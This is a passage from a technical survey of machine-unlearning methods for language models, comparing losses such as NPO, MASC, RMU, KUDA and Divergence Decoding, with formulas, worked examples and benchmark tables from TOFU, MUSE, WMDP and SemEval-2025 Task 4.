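With $\beta = 1$ and $q = 0.9$, the factor is about 0.19 for a five-token answer and 0.019 for a fifty-token answer. The longer answer has ten times as many tokens contributing to the gradient, so dividing by answer length makes the two answers' total gradients roughly equal. When $q$ falls to 0.1, both factors drop to about a fifth of these values.

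On the 5 per cent task with Llama-2-7B-chat, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99, against 0.79 for NPO. Model utility fell only from 0.62 to 0.58 with SimNPO and to 0.57 with NPO, but ROUGE-L on the fictitious authors that the model should have kept fell much further, from 0.98 to 0.54 with SimNPO and to 0.47 with NPO.

Because SimNPO has no reference model, its forget loss also has no term that keeps the model near its starting point. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that SimNPO often drifts away and loses a great deal of utility, even with a retain term. Hu and colleagues saw no such drift in their test of an 8-billion-parameter model, but SimNPO did no better than NPO. Both scored 60.5 on competence, and SimNPO left slightly more of the target knowledge, 54.9 against 50.6 for NPO.

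### Where the probability goes

Probabilities must add up to 1, so making the forgotten token less likely makes some other tokens more likely. A single training step raises the logit of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the logit of the most likely alternative rises most. Less likely alternatives can even lose probability, because the softmax function depends only on the differences between logits.

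Suppose the target has a probability of 0.01 and three alternatives have 0.60, 0.30 and 0.09. One training step against the target with $\eta = 1$ raises the leading alternative to 0.68 and lowers the other two to 0.25 and 0.06. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and shows that it grows stronger as the target becomes less likely. Continuing to train against a forgotten answer therefore mostly concentrates probability on the model's most likely alternative.

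Li and colleagues argue that the most likely alternative to the original text is often the same fact in other words. After NPO, their 1-billion-parameter Llama model no longer gave the original sentence about an author who "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". It answered "She mainly writes in English", which still states the fact, even though the original wording had a probability of 0.06 and ROUGE-L was 0.20. To keep probability from moving to the nearest paraphrase, they suppress the model's own most confident answers along with the original text.

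### A margin and a stopping rule

None of these losses determines when a text is improbable enough, so developers usually train for a fixed number of passes, save several versions of the model and then test them all. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) proposes MASC, a method whose loss also determines when to stop training.

MASC goes through a forget text token by token, each time giving the model the correct preceding tokens. It compares the target token $y_t$ with a set $S_k$ of rivals, the $k$ other tokens that the model considers most likely. The margin is

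$$m_t = \beta z_{y_t} - \log \sum_{v \in S_k} e^{\beta z_v}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the margin is the logarithm of the target's probability divided by the combined probability of its rivals. If the target has probability 0.6 and the rivals together have 0.3, the margin is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and the target has two thirds of their combined probability.

The developer sets a limit $\rho$ on that share, which corresponds to a limit $\tau = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$ on the margin. With $\rho = 0.5$ the limit is zero, so the target may be no likelier than its rivals combined. The forget loss for the token is

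$$\frac{1}{b}\max\bigl(0,\; m_t - (\tau - b)\bigr),$$

where $b$ is a small buffer. Once the margin is safely below the limit the loss is zero and the push on that token stops altogether, whereas NPO's push only fades. A KL term on the retain set holds the rest of the model in place.

During training, MASC regularly checks a sample of 8 to 16 forget texts and counts the share of tokens still above the limit. Training stops when that share is at or below a tolerance $\alpha$. The same rule would not work unchanged for gradient difference and SimNPO, because they hardly changed that share in the experiments.

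If a text of $T$ tokens meets the condition with $\beta = 1$, the probability that the model reproduces it exactly has an upper bound:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \le \rho^{\lceil (1-\alpha)T \rceil}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, at least 16 tokens of a 20-token text have a probability of 0.5 or less. The other four could each have a probability of 1, so the probability of the whole text is at most $0.5^{16}$, or about 1 in 65,000. The settings for TOFU were looser, with $\rho = 0.7$ and $\alpha = 0.475$, which raises the bound for 20 tokens to about 2 per cent. The stopping rule also averages over several texts, so an individual text may fail the condition even when the average meets it.

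The bound covers only one exact sequence of tokens. The probability of a paraphrase such as "Her dad made bread for a living" could rise while that of the original, "The father of Mirela Tonescu was a baker", falls. Like gradient ascent, MASC raises the logits of the most likely alternative tokens most, so the loss doesn't steer probability away from paraphrases.

The model can leak the fact even in its original wording. If each word counts as one token, the sentence about the baker has eight tokens, and $\alpha = 0.2$ leaves one unconstrained. If that token is "baker", a model given the first seven words could complete the sentence with certainty, even though the bound is still below 1 per cent. Di Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not control paraphrases, and say that controlling them would require a definition of forgetting that does not depend on wording.

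The bound also assumes that the software samples tokens at random according to their probabilities. A target with a probability of 0.4 satisfies $\rho = 0.5$ if ten rivals share 0.5 between them, but it may still be the most likely token, and software that always picks the most likely token would then produce it. The number of rivals, $k$, matters for a similar reason, since the combined probability of a larger group can more easily exceed the target's. When Di Gennaro and colleagues increased $k$ from 10 to 1,000 on TOFU, ROUGE-L on the forgotten answers rose from 0.30 to 0.64.

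### The methods compared at 7 billion parameters

Di Gennaro and colleagues ran all these methods on 7-billion-parameter models, using Llama-2-7B for TOFU's 10 per cent task and the MUSE news articles, and ICLM-7B for the Harry Potter novels. In the table, lower scores on the forget set mean more forgetting, and the retrained model's score is the target. The MUSE columns give scores out of 100 for questions about the contents of the texts.

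| Method | TOFU: forget-set ROUGE-L | TOFU: model utility | News: target knowledge | News: retained knowledge | Books: target knowledge | Books: retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.98 | 0.63 | 66.5 | 54.9 | 47.1 | 69.1 |
| Retrained reference | 0.40 | 0.61 | 32.6 | 55.3 | 30.3 | 68.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.40 | 0.56 | 25.3 | 34.4 | 0 | 41.2 |
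| NPO | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO with KL retain term | 0.64 | 0.52 | 51.8 | 44.4 | 23.3 | 67.7 |
| SimNPO | 0.65 | 0.60 | 45.8 | 37.0 | 0 | 47.8 |
| MASC | 0.37 | 0.67 | 19.4 | 23.1 | 30.9 | 65.3 |

On both MUSE tasks, gradient ascent and plain NPO reduced the retained-knowledge score to zero. On TOFU, models trained with the same methods kept most of their utility. NPO's fading factor limits the size of its updates on the forget set, but its loss doesn't measure the effect on other texts. With a KL retain term, NPO scored 44.4 on retained knowledge for the news and 67.7 for the novels.

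In the news results, word-for-word reproduction of the articles also fell much further than knowledge of their contents. NPO with the retain term reduced reproduction from 57.3 to 6.3, well below the 20.3 of a model retrained without the articles. It reduced knowledge only from 66.5 to 51.8, while the retrained model scored 32.6. SimNPO left a similar gap. Both methods made the articles less likely than they would be under a model that never saw them, but left much of the information available.

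MASC did best on the novels, where both scores were close to those of the retrained model. On the news, it removed too much. Target knowledge fell well below the retrained model's level, and the model lost more than half of the knowledge it was supposed to keep, a larger loss than with gradient difference or SimNPO.

On TOFU, MASC has the highest utility, even higher than the original model's. But the model got worse on the fictitious authors it was supposed to remember, with ROUGE-L falling from 0.98 to 0.90 and the probability of the right answers from 0.99 to 0.83. The amount of forgetting also varied considerably between runs.

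MASC's clearest advantage is speed. On one H100 processor, it took 88 seconds on TOFU, compared with 307 for gradient ascent and 983 for NPO with the retain term. MASC trained only LoRA matrices in these runs. When it updated all the weights, it took 141 seconds. Di Gennaro and colleagues also tried smaller models, down to 0.5 billion parameters, which kept less of their other knowledge.

No method came close to passing TOFU's statistical test. MASC had the highest average forget quality, about 3 in 10 million, and NPO with the retain term scored far lower. Yet Zhang and colleagues reported a passing value, above 0.05, for NPO with a different retain term on the same task, also using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They reported each method at the pass where its forget quality peaked, while the later comparison measured the competing methods at the end of a fixed schedule. Much of NPO's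 apparent success may therefore depend on stopping training at the right pass, and a developer would need a retrained reference model to find that pass by computing forget quality.

### Training towards a replacement

Di Gennaro and colleagues point out that the usual forget losses specify what should become less likely but not what the model should do instead. The result can be worse than gibberish. In tests reported in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with gradient difference answered a question about a real singer by inventing allegations of a serious crime.

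The simplest replacement is a refusal. The developer pairs each forget-set question with "I don't know" and trains the model on these pairs in the ordinary way. Zhang and colleagues found that 7-billion-parameter models trained like this tended to refuse common-sense questions too. The training also changes how an answer starts, but the model may still complete a sentence that is already under way, such as "Her year of birth is".

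The forget loss of JensUn++, the method of Peleg and colleagues, addresses this second weakness. It takes the first $i$ tokens of the original answer, with $i$ chosen at random, and appends a refusal. For the baker, one such sequence might be "The father of Mirela Tonescu was a" followed by "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." The model thus learns to break off exactly where the fact would come. Writing $\tilde y$ for the mixed sequence, the loss is

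$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}_i\left[\sum_t w_t\, \mathrm{JS}\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \tilde y_{<t}) \,\|\, \delta_{s_t}\bigr)\right],$$

where $\delta_{s_t}$ puts all the probability on the desired token $s_t$. Within the borrowed part of the answer, the desired token is always the first token of the refusal, so every position there teaches the model to start refusing. The weights $w_t$ give the first token of the sequence half of the total, because an answer that starts wrongly rarely recovers.

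JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. It cannot exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69, so this forget loss cannot grow without limit as it can in gradient ascent. The retain loss uses the same measure to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones.

JensUn++ also deals with the imbalance that weakens gradient difference. At each step, it multiplies the forget loss by the size of the retain gradient divided by the size of the forget gradient, both measured at the logits. If the forget gradient is ten times as large, the forget loss is multiplied by one tenth. This makes the two gradients similar in size, so the developer's weights set the balance between them. In sequential tests on two 3-billion-parameter models, the resulting refusals contained no gibberish.

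A developer could instead train the model to give wrong answers. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* that this adds knowledge without removing any. They describe a model's knowledge as a network of links, such as one from a person to a birthplace. Training on a false birthplace creates a new link but leaves the true one in place, so the model may still give the true birthplace when a question rules out the false one.

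Suppose the planted answer has a probability of 0.7 among five options, the true one has 0.2, and the other three share 0.1. Removing the planted answer raises the true one's probability to two thirds. If all five had a probability of 0.2, removing one would leave the other four equally likely.

Their method, DF-MCQ (distribution flattening over multiple-choice questions), therefore trains the model towards evenly spread answers. A language model writes 300 to 400 questions about each person to be forgotten, and the forget loss is

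$$\ell_f = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(P_\theta(c \mid x)\,\|\,U(c)\bigr),$$

where $c$ ranges over the option letters and $U$ gives each the same probability. Nobody has to supply the correct answers, since the aim is to flatten whatever preference the model has. To stop the model from flattening its answers to every question, a retain loss holds it to its original answers about other people.

Sun and colleagues tested DF-MCQ by trying to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct forget ten real people, two at a time. They compared it with WHP+, which trains a model on biographies of other people with the target's name inserted. On five-option questions about the forgotten people, the original model scored 74 per cent, the WHP+ model 37 per cent and the DF-MCQ model 19 per cent, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. On open questions, the DF-MCQ model refused 93 per cent of the time and the WHP+ model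 9 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 88 per cent of the time after DF-MCQ, but only with larger LoRA matrices.

These results support the argument about wrong answers better than they support the claim that DF-MCQ removes knowledge. The method trains the model to give each option in a multiple-choice question equal probability, and Sun and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until the model refused to write about the person. A model could do both by learning to react to a name. When Sun and colleagues forced the DF-MCQ model to answer yes or no, it said yes to 78 per cent of the true statements about the forgotten people and to between 58 and 66 per cent of the false ones. With only 23 true statements, the gap could be due to chance, but some knowledge may have survived.

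DF-MCQ also lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related facts that the model should have kept. Accuracy fell from 77 to 63 per cent, but only to 73 per cent with WHP+. Sun and colleagues themselves doubt that hiding and removing are sharply distinct. They argue that, with enough different wrong answers, dropping the true link would be easier for a model than memorising all the false ones.

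## Changing internal activations, a few weights or only the output step

All the losses described so far depend on the model's output probabilities. A developer can also train on the activations, which are the vectors each layer passes to the next, train only a small part of the weights, or leave the weights unchanged and correct the model's predictions as it produces them. These choices rest on different assumptions about where a model stores its facts.

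### Pushing activations off course

Li, Pan and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) in 2024, together with the WMDP benchmark. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, write its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\bigl[\lVert a_\theta(x) - c\,u\rVert^2\bigr] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\bigl[\lVert a_\theta(x) - a_0(x)\rVert^2\bigr].$$

Here $a_\theta(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer of the model being trained, and $a_0(x)$ is the same activation in the original model. The direction $u$ is random but fixed, and $c$ sets how far along it the activation should go. The first part of the loss pulls activations on forget text towards the point $cu$, which is unrelated to the text, so later layers receive little usable information. The second part keeps activations on retain text close to their original values.

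Both parts of RMU's loss are squared distances, so neither can fall below zero. The gradient of the forget part is zero once the activation reaches $cu$, so RMU does not diverge as gradient ascent does. RMU also updates only a few layers, which developers find by trial and error.

The two parts conflict when the forget and retain texts produce similar activations. If questions about two invented authors produce almost the same activations at the chosen layer, training can hardly move one set to $cu$ without moving the other. TOFU probably has this problem, since its questions about forgotten and remembered authors share a format and style.

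Di Gennaro and colleagues also tested RMU in their comparison of 7-billion-parameter models (ICLM for the novels, Llama 2 for the rest).

| Measure | Original model | RMU | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU: forget-set ROUGE-L | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| TOFU: model utility | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| News: target knowledge | 66.5 | 47.8 | 32.6 |
| News: retained knowledge | 54.9 | 42.0 | 55.3 |
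| Books: target knowledge | 47.1 | 22.4 | 30.3 |
| Books: retained knowledge | 69.1 | 60.8 | 68.7 |

On TOFU, RMU closed only about a tenth of the ROUGE-L gap to the retrained model, and the answers it was meant to remove kept an average probability of 0.90. Utility hardly fell because the model hardly changed. On the news and the novels, RMU removed much more of the target knowledge but also more of the knowledge it was meant to keep. It did better on the novels than on the news, perhaps because the novels' retain set is an encyclopedia, which reads quite differently from a novel, while the news task randomly splits a single collection of articles into forget and retain sets.

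RMU can forget more on TOFU, as Merchant and Levy (2026) found in *Divergence Decoding* when they searched for its best settings on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (8 billion parameters). The model they selected forgot slightly more than a retrained one would, but its utility fell to 0.69 of the original level.

The conflict is much milder on WMDP, where the forget texts concern biosecurity and cybersecurity and the retain texts are general Wikipedia articles. With Zephyr-7B, Fang and colleagues found that RMU cut accuracy on the hazardous questions from 51.6 to 28.4 per cent and MMLU only from 58.1 to 56.9. When they replaced the Wikipedia articles with harmless texts on neighbouring subjects, MMLU fell to about 52 at a similar level of forgetting. The gradients of the two parts of the loss were mostly at angles of 90 to 120 degrees to each other, and beyond 90 degrees a small step that improves one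 part makes the other worse.

KUDA, the method that Fang and colleagues propose, has no random target. It turns the activation away from its own original direction:

$$\ell_f = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,(1-\cos(a_\theta(x), a_0(x)))\bigr).$$

The cosine is 1 when the two activations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. As in NPO, a factor on the gradient shrinks as forgetting proceeds. By the time the activations are perpendicular, the factor has fallen from 1 to 0.24 with $\beta = 2$, but only to 0.95 with $\beta = 0.1$.

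KUDA also filters each update to protect other knowledge. If training changes a weight matrix by $\Delta W$, the output for an input $k$ changes by $\Delta W k$, which is zero if $\Delta W$ acts only on directions that $k$ doesn't use. For example, if inputs have three coordinates and the retain texts use only the first two, training can change the weights for the third without affecting those texts. Real inputs use almost every direction a little, so KUDA allows changes in a direction if the retain texts use it less than a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold allows more forgetting but also more damage to other knowledge.

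KUDA's gain over RMU was largest on Qwen3-8B. RMU left WMDP accuracy at 35.3 per cent and cut MMLU from 73.0 to 60.0, while KUDA reached 27.1 per cent and kept MMLU at 68.9. On the MUSE news articles with Llama-2-7B, KUDA scored 53.1 on retained knowledge, against 55.0 originally. Its score on target knowledge fell to 0.3, compared with 33.3 for a model that never saw the articles. Fang and colleagues count any score below that reference as complete forgetting. By the formal definition, a score of 0.3 is a failure, because the model misses questions that a model without the articles could answer.

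### Redirecting activations to a refusal

Activations pushed in a random direction can lead to irrelevant or garbled answers. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, instead chose a destination from which the model already answers sensibly. They collected reference prompts that the model declines, either harmful requests or questions about things that do not exist, such as the capital of an invented country. At one layer, they subtracted the average activation on the forget prompts from the average on these reference prompts:

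$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\mathrm{ref}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\mathrm{ref}}} a_0(x) - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x \in F} a_0(x).$$

Training then moves each forget activation towards $a_0(x) + r$ and keeps each retain activation at $a_0(x)$. It changes only the last matrix in the layer's feed-forward block. The block's output is linear in that matrix, so a formula like the one for linear regression gives the best solution directly, although ordinary training takes less computation in practice. Shen and colleagues chose the layer by comparing the model's answers after training at different layers. They wanted answers close in meaning to a plain statement that it doesn't know and far from a warning that the request is dangerous.

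When asked for the date of an invented contract, the resulting Llama-2-7B model replied that it could not determine the date and named both companies. On PISTOL, a benchmark with questions about such contracts, LUNAR had a "deviation score" of 7.8 with this model, compared with 22.8 for the best competing method (lower is better).

The retrained model scored 34.1, far worse than LUNAR. The deviation score treats zero overlap with the forgotten answer as ideal, and the retrained model gave wrong dates, which can share wording with the right ones. LUNAR's better score therefore shows that it refuses well, not that it behaves like a model that never saw the data. Shen and colleagues chose the feed-forward matrix because they believe such matrices store facts, but their loss requires only that the forget prompts lead to a refusal, which a model could give with the facts still in its weights.

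LUNAR's success may also depend on the size of the task. Merchant and Levy ran it on TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the edited model scored the same as the untouched one on forgetting, privacy and utility. Their model had to forget 20 authors, whereas the activation plots from the original TOFU experiment show a model forgetting one. A single average shift in activations may work better for one author than for 20.

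### Training only some of the weights

Unlearning with LoRA alone assumes that a small added change is enough to stop the model from producing a fact. It makes no claim about where the fact is stored. *Atyaephyra at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Bronec and Helcl, 2025) describes a competition entry that combined NPO with rank-5 LoRA matrices in the attention layers. The competition used the LUME data and OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The added term $BAx$ is zero whenever $Ax$ is zero, so the update responds to at most five independent input directions and leaves the matrix's response to all the others unchanged.

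Freezing the original weights also saves memory. NPO and the KL retain term both need the original model's predictions, which usually requires keeping a second copy of the model. Bronec and Helcl get them from the same model by switching off the added matrices.

Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, assumed that facts sit in particular layers and used causal tracing to look for those layers. They asked each OLMo model questions about invented people, such as a request for someone's Social Security number, and recorded the activations while it answered correctly. They then added random noise to the person's name, which made the answer wrong. With the noise still in place, they restored the recorded activation at one layer and one position in the text. If the right answer returned, that activation carried information needed for the answer.

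Layers 0 to 5 mattered most in both models. Agrawal and Huang froze the others and trained with a form of gradient difference in which the weight on the retain loss grows exponentially as that loss rises. On the 7-billion-parameter model, training every layer left accuracy at 0 per cent on the forget set and 34 per cent on the retain set, compared with 15 and 95 per cent when they trained only layers 0 to 5.

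They also trained the feed-forward and attention weights in these layers separately. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 29 per cent when they trained only the feed-forward weights and to 61 per cent when they trained only the attention weights. The feed-forward weights evidently matter more, but training both produced the best forgetting within these layers, so the result does not support the idea that facts are stored in feed-forward weights alone. Freezing most layers did not protect general competence in the competition itself, where the 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score fell from 0.51 to 0.28.

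Causal tracing identifies activations that the model needs for an answer, but these may not be the best places to edit. Fang and colleagues use it to choose layers for KUDA. They found that layers at either end of the range with high tracing scores were poor choices, so KUDA selects a block of neighbouring layers further inside that range.

Another approach combines two models after training. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, trained two LoRA versions of OLMo-7B with the same loss but different settings. One forgot too much and the other too little. They merged the two sets of matrices with TIES-Merging, an existing procedure that first sets the smallest changes to zero, in this case about a fifth of them. For each remaining number, it then finds the dominant sign and averages only the changes with that sign. For example, changes of +0.4 and +0.2 become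 +0.3, while +0.4 and −0.1 become +0.4. The procedure is based on the assumption that large changes that have the same sign in both models are the useful ones, wherever they occur in the network.

In local tests, the membership-inference AUC was 0.02 for one model and 0.82 for the other, and merging them brought it to 0.50, the ideal value. But on the organisers' unreleased data, the merged system scored close to the worst possible on the same test. Merging also could not repair the damage from the training. For example, when Xu and colleagues asked the unlearned model which city the Eiffel Tower is in, it answered with a row of sixes.

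### Rewriting stored facts

The most specific claim about storage comes from model editing, a field that tries to change single facts in a trained model. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, adapt it to forgetting. They apply the lookup-table picture of recall to the last matrix $W$ of a feed-forward block. The model computes the key $k$ at the last token of a subject such as "Paris", and the matrix turns it into the value $m = Wk$. To make the model forget, they look for a new matrix $\tilde W$ that minimises

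$$\lVert M_f^{\top}\tilde W K_f\rVert^2 + \lVert \tilde W K_f - M_n\rVert^2 + \lVert \tilde W K_0 - M_0\rVert^2.$$

$K_f$ and $M_f$ contain the keys and old values of the facts to be forgotten. $M_n$ contains neutral values, such as the value for the end-of-text token, and $K_0$ and $M_0$ contain 100,000 sampled entries that represent general knowledge. The first term makes the new values perpendicular to the old ones, the second moves them to the neutral values, and the third keeps everything else unchanged.

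Lin and colleagues make the first term exactly zero by multiplying the matrix by a projection that deletes every component along the old values. If an old value points along the first coordinate, an output of (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). They then compute the rest of the solution with a formula, without a training loop. They use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit.

The projection applies to the layer's output for every input, including text unrelated to the forgotten facts. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, forgetting 50 facts removes at most 50 of the 3,072 activation dimensions, but forgetting 1,000 could remove almost a third. For larger sets of facts, Lin and colleagues therefore use a gradient-based variant that adds a change to $W$ and, much like KUDA, restricts it to directions that the general inputs do not use.

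They tested this variant on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 1,000 facts at a time. On MCF, a dataset of subject–relation pairs, the average probability of the original answers fell from 22 per cent to zero. On ZsRE, a dataset of questions, it fell only from 34 to 25 per cent, so most of the knowledge remained. The score for neighbouring facts also dropped, from 20.6 to 12.4 on MCF and from 29.6 to 25.3 on ZsRE. The model's ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed.

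Another weakness of the lookup-table picture is that a language model processes text from left to right. In "Paris is the capital of France", it computes the key for "Paris" before it processes "is the capital of", so redirecting that key may disturb everything else the model has learned about Paris.

### Correcting the predictions

Divergence Decoding, the method that Merchant and Levy propose, leaves the model's weights unchanged and runs two small auxiliary models beside it. On TOFU, the first auxiliary model, $p$, has learned about all the fictitious authors, and the second, $q$, about all except those to be forgotten. The difference between them estimates what the forget set added. Whenever the large model $P$ predicts a token, the software corrects its logits:

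$$\hat z = z_P + \alpha\,(z_q - z_p).$$

This multiplies each token's probability by $(q/p)^{\alpha}$ and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the large model gives "baker" 0.9 and "plumber" 0.1. The first auxiliary model ($p$) gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and the second ($q$), which was not trained on text about this author, gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected probability of "baker" is 0.36, and with $\alpha = 1.5$ it is 0.12. Another version of the method blocks the $k$ tokens that the forget set favoured most.

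Merchant and Levy applied both versions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TOFU's 10 per cent task, with auxiliary models of 1 or 3 billion parameters. The table shows the settings with their best overall scores. A higher forgetting score means less of the target knowledge remains, and a privacy score near 1 means membership inference gives about the same result as on the retrained model. Utility is measured relative to the original model.

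| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Retrained reference | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Two 1-billion auxiliaries, α = 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Two 3-billion auxiliaries, α = 1.2 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Two 1-billion auxiliaries, 20 tokens blocked | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Two 3-billion auxiliaries, 20 tokens blocked | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

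Tripling the size of the auxiliary models barely changed the overall score, though the larger ones needed a weaker correction. Blocking tokens scored higher overall than retraining because the overall score keeps rising when a model forgets more than the reference level. The logit correction came closer to the retrained model on every measure.

Size mattered more on the MUSE news data, where Merchant and Levy saw a clearer gain when going from 1.3 to 2.7 billion parameters. They also tried trigram models, which use simple counts to predict each token from the two before it. These failed almost entirely on TOFU but worked surprisingly well in some MUSE tests, mainly where the questions resembled the training text. On TOFU, model family mattered much more than size. With auxiliary models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters from the OLMo, Gemma and Qwen families, the overall score never exceeded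 0.59.

Two auxiliary models with $n$ parameters each increase the computation of a model with $N$ parameters by a fraction of about $2n/N$. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the increase is 25 per cent with 1-billion-parameter auxiliaries and 75 per cent with 3-billion-parameter ones. Running the models in parallel on separate processors kept the added waiting time to about half a per cent or less. The developer must still train the second auxiliary model on the retained data, without the forget set, but it is much smaller than the main model.

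Divergence Decoding is designed to suppress knowledge without changing the large model's weights, so anyone who can run the model without the correction gets the original answers. Fang and colleagues exclude methods of this kind from their comparison for that reason, and warn that an attacker could recover the knowledge from the model's intermediate activations. The first auxiliary model has also learned the forget set, which is a problem if the purpose is to delete someone's records.

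Merchant and Levy argue that many practical uses do not require changing the weights, such as when users can reach the model only through the developer's own service. For other uses, they train the large model to reproduce the corrected predictions on the forget set, so that it no longer needs the auxiliaries. This version scored 0.73 overall on TOFU. The training changes the weights, but it only teaches the model to imitate suppressed output, which the model could learn to do without losing the underlying facts.

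## What 1 to 7 billion parameter models lose when they forget

Most of the results so far come from papers that propose a method, and the people who designed each method also chose its settings and often its tests. A 2025 competition gives a more independent measure of what models lose when they forget. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes how 24 teams tried to make the LUME benchmark's two fine-tuned OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, forget roughly half of the benchmark's stories and biographies.

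Teams submitted code rather than models, and the organisers ran each program within a time limit on forget and retain sets that the teams had never seen. With access to those sets, a team could have trained a fresh copy of OLMo on the retain set alone and scored highly without unlearning anything.

### The scoring rule

The final score is the plain average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

$$\text{final} = \tfrac{1}{3}(T + M + U).$$

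The task score $T$ is the harmonic mean of 12 measurements. For each of the three kinds of text, the organisers measured how closely the model's completions of passages matched the reference text (by ROUGE-L) and how often it answered questions correctly, on both the forget set and the retain set. Each forget-set score is subtracted from 1, so a high $T$ means the model forgot what it should and kept the rest.

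$M$ comes from membership inference:

$$M = 1 - 2\,|\mathrm{AUC} - 0.5|.$$

It is 1 when the attack does no better than guessing. $U$ is accuracy on MMLU.

General competence counts for little in this average. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.494 on MMLU before unlearning, and guessing yields about 0.25. A team whose model fell to the level of guessing would lose only 0.08 from its final score. The organisers therefore ranked a 7-billion-parameter entry only if its MMLU score stayed above 0.371, three quarters of the original value. A model could still lose half of its margin over guessing and be ranked. They set no minimum for the 1-billion-parameter model because it was close to guessing from the start.

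### Results at 7 billion parameters

The table shows the five top-ranked teams, one entry that failed the MMLU condition (SHA256), and four standard methods that the organisers ran as baselines. Agrawal and Huang list the baseline scores.

| Entry (7 billion parameters) | Task | MMLU | Membership inference | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.443 | 0.847 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.471 | 0.048 | 0.487 |
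| YNU | 0.834 | 0.436 | 0.139 | 0.470 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.485 | 0.256 | 0.376 |
| ishumei-Chinchunmei | 0.496 | 0.481 | 0 | 0.326 |
| SHA256 (not ranked) | 0.964 | 0.275 | 0.894 | 0.711 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0.269 | 0.912 | 0.394 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 0 | 0.269 | 0.916 | 0.395 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 0.348 | 0.382 | 0.243 |
| NPO | 0.021 | 0.463 | 0.080 | 0.188 |

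The winners, AILS-NTUA, used gradient difference with LoRA and mixed small portions of the forget set with much more retain data. Their model was the only one in the top five to do well on both the task score and membership inference. Its margin over guessing on MMLU fell by about a fifth, and the organisers mention reports that it produced garbage on certain prompts.

The winning model also lost much of the exact wording of the texts it was meant to keep, but most of the facts remained. Its ROUGE-L was 0.49 on passages from the retained stories and 0.56 on the retained real biographies, although the fine-tuned model had reproduced such passages perfectly. It still answered 76 and 84 per cent of the questions about them, respectively.

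ZJUKLAB (Xu and colleagues) came second by merging two unlearned models. Its task score of 0.944 was the highest of any ranked team, but its membership-inference score of 0.048 pulled the final score down to 0.487. The organisers take the low score as a sign that the model still held some of the forgotten information. The score alone doesn't show this, because an AUC of 0.976 and an AUC of 0.024 would both give 0.048. One of the two merged models had an AUC of 0.022 in local tests, so the merged model may well have overshot too, making the forgotten biographies so improbable that they stood out.

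The rows for the second- and third-place teams seem to be swapped in the published breakdown by kind of text, because the harmonic mean of each row matches the other team's task score. If so, the second-place team scored at least 0.75 on every retain-set measure, better than the winner.

Judging by MMLU, the runner-up also seems to have lost little general knowledge, as its score fell only from 0.494 to 0.471. But on 50 common-knowledge questions that Xu and colleagues wrote, such as what the capital of France is, its share of correct answers fell from 0.88 to 0.35. Its MMLU score in the same local tests was still 0.480. Xu and colleagues modelled their questions on those in the forget set, so the drop probably overstates the loss of general knowledge overall. It does show that a model can still choose the right letter on MMLU after it has stopped answering many simple questions correctly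 in its own words.

The fourth team, Mr. Snuffleupagus, used RMU and kept MMLU almost unchanged. Its model answered none of the questions about the invented people it should forget, and only 17 per cent of those about the ones it should remember. The biographies all follow the same pattern, and RMU works poorly when forget and retain texts produce similar activations.

### The entry that forgot best

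SHA256, the entry from Agrawal and Huang, would have won without the MMLU condition. Their system trained only the first six layers, and its task score of 0.964 was higher than any ranked team's. But its MMLU score fell by 46 per cent, from 0.509 (their own measurement of the original model) to 0.275. Guessing would score 0.25, so the model lost about 90 per cent of its margin above chance.

Agrawal and Huang blame the size of the organisers' private dataset. It was about twice as large as the public one, so their program made more updates than they had planned for. They suggest that larger models need fewer updates. In their own tests on the public data, the same six layers gave a task score of 0.775 and an MMLU score of 0.410.

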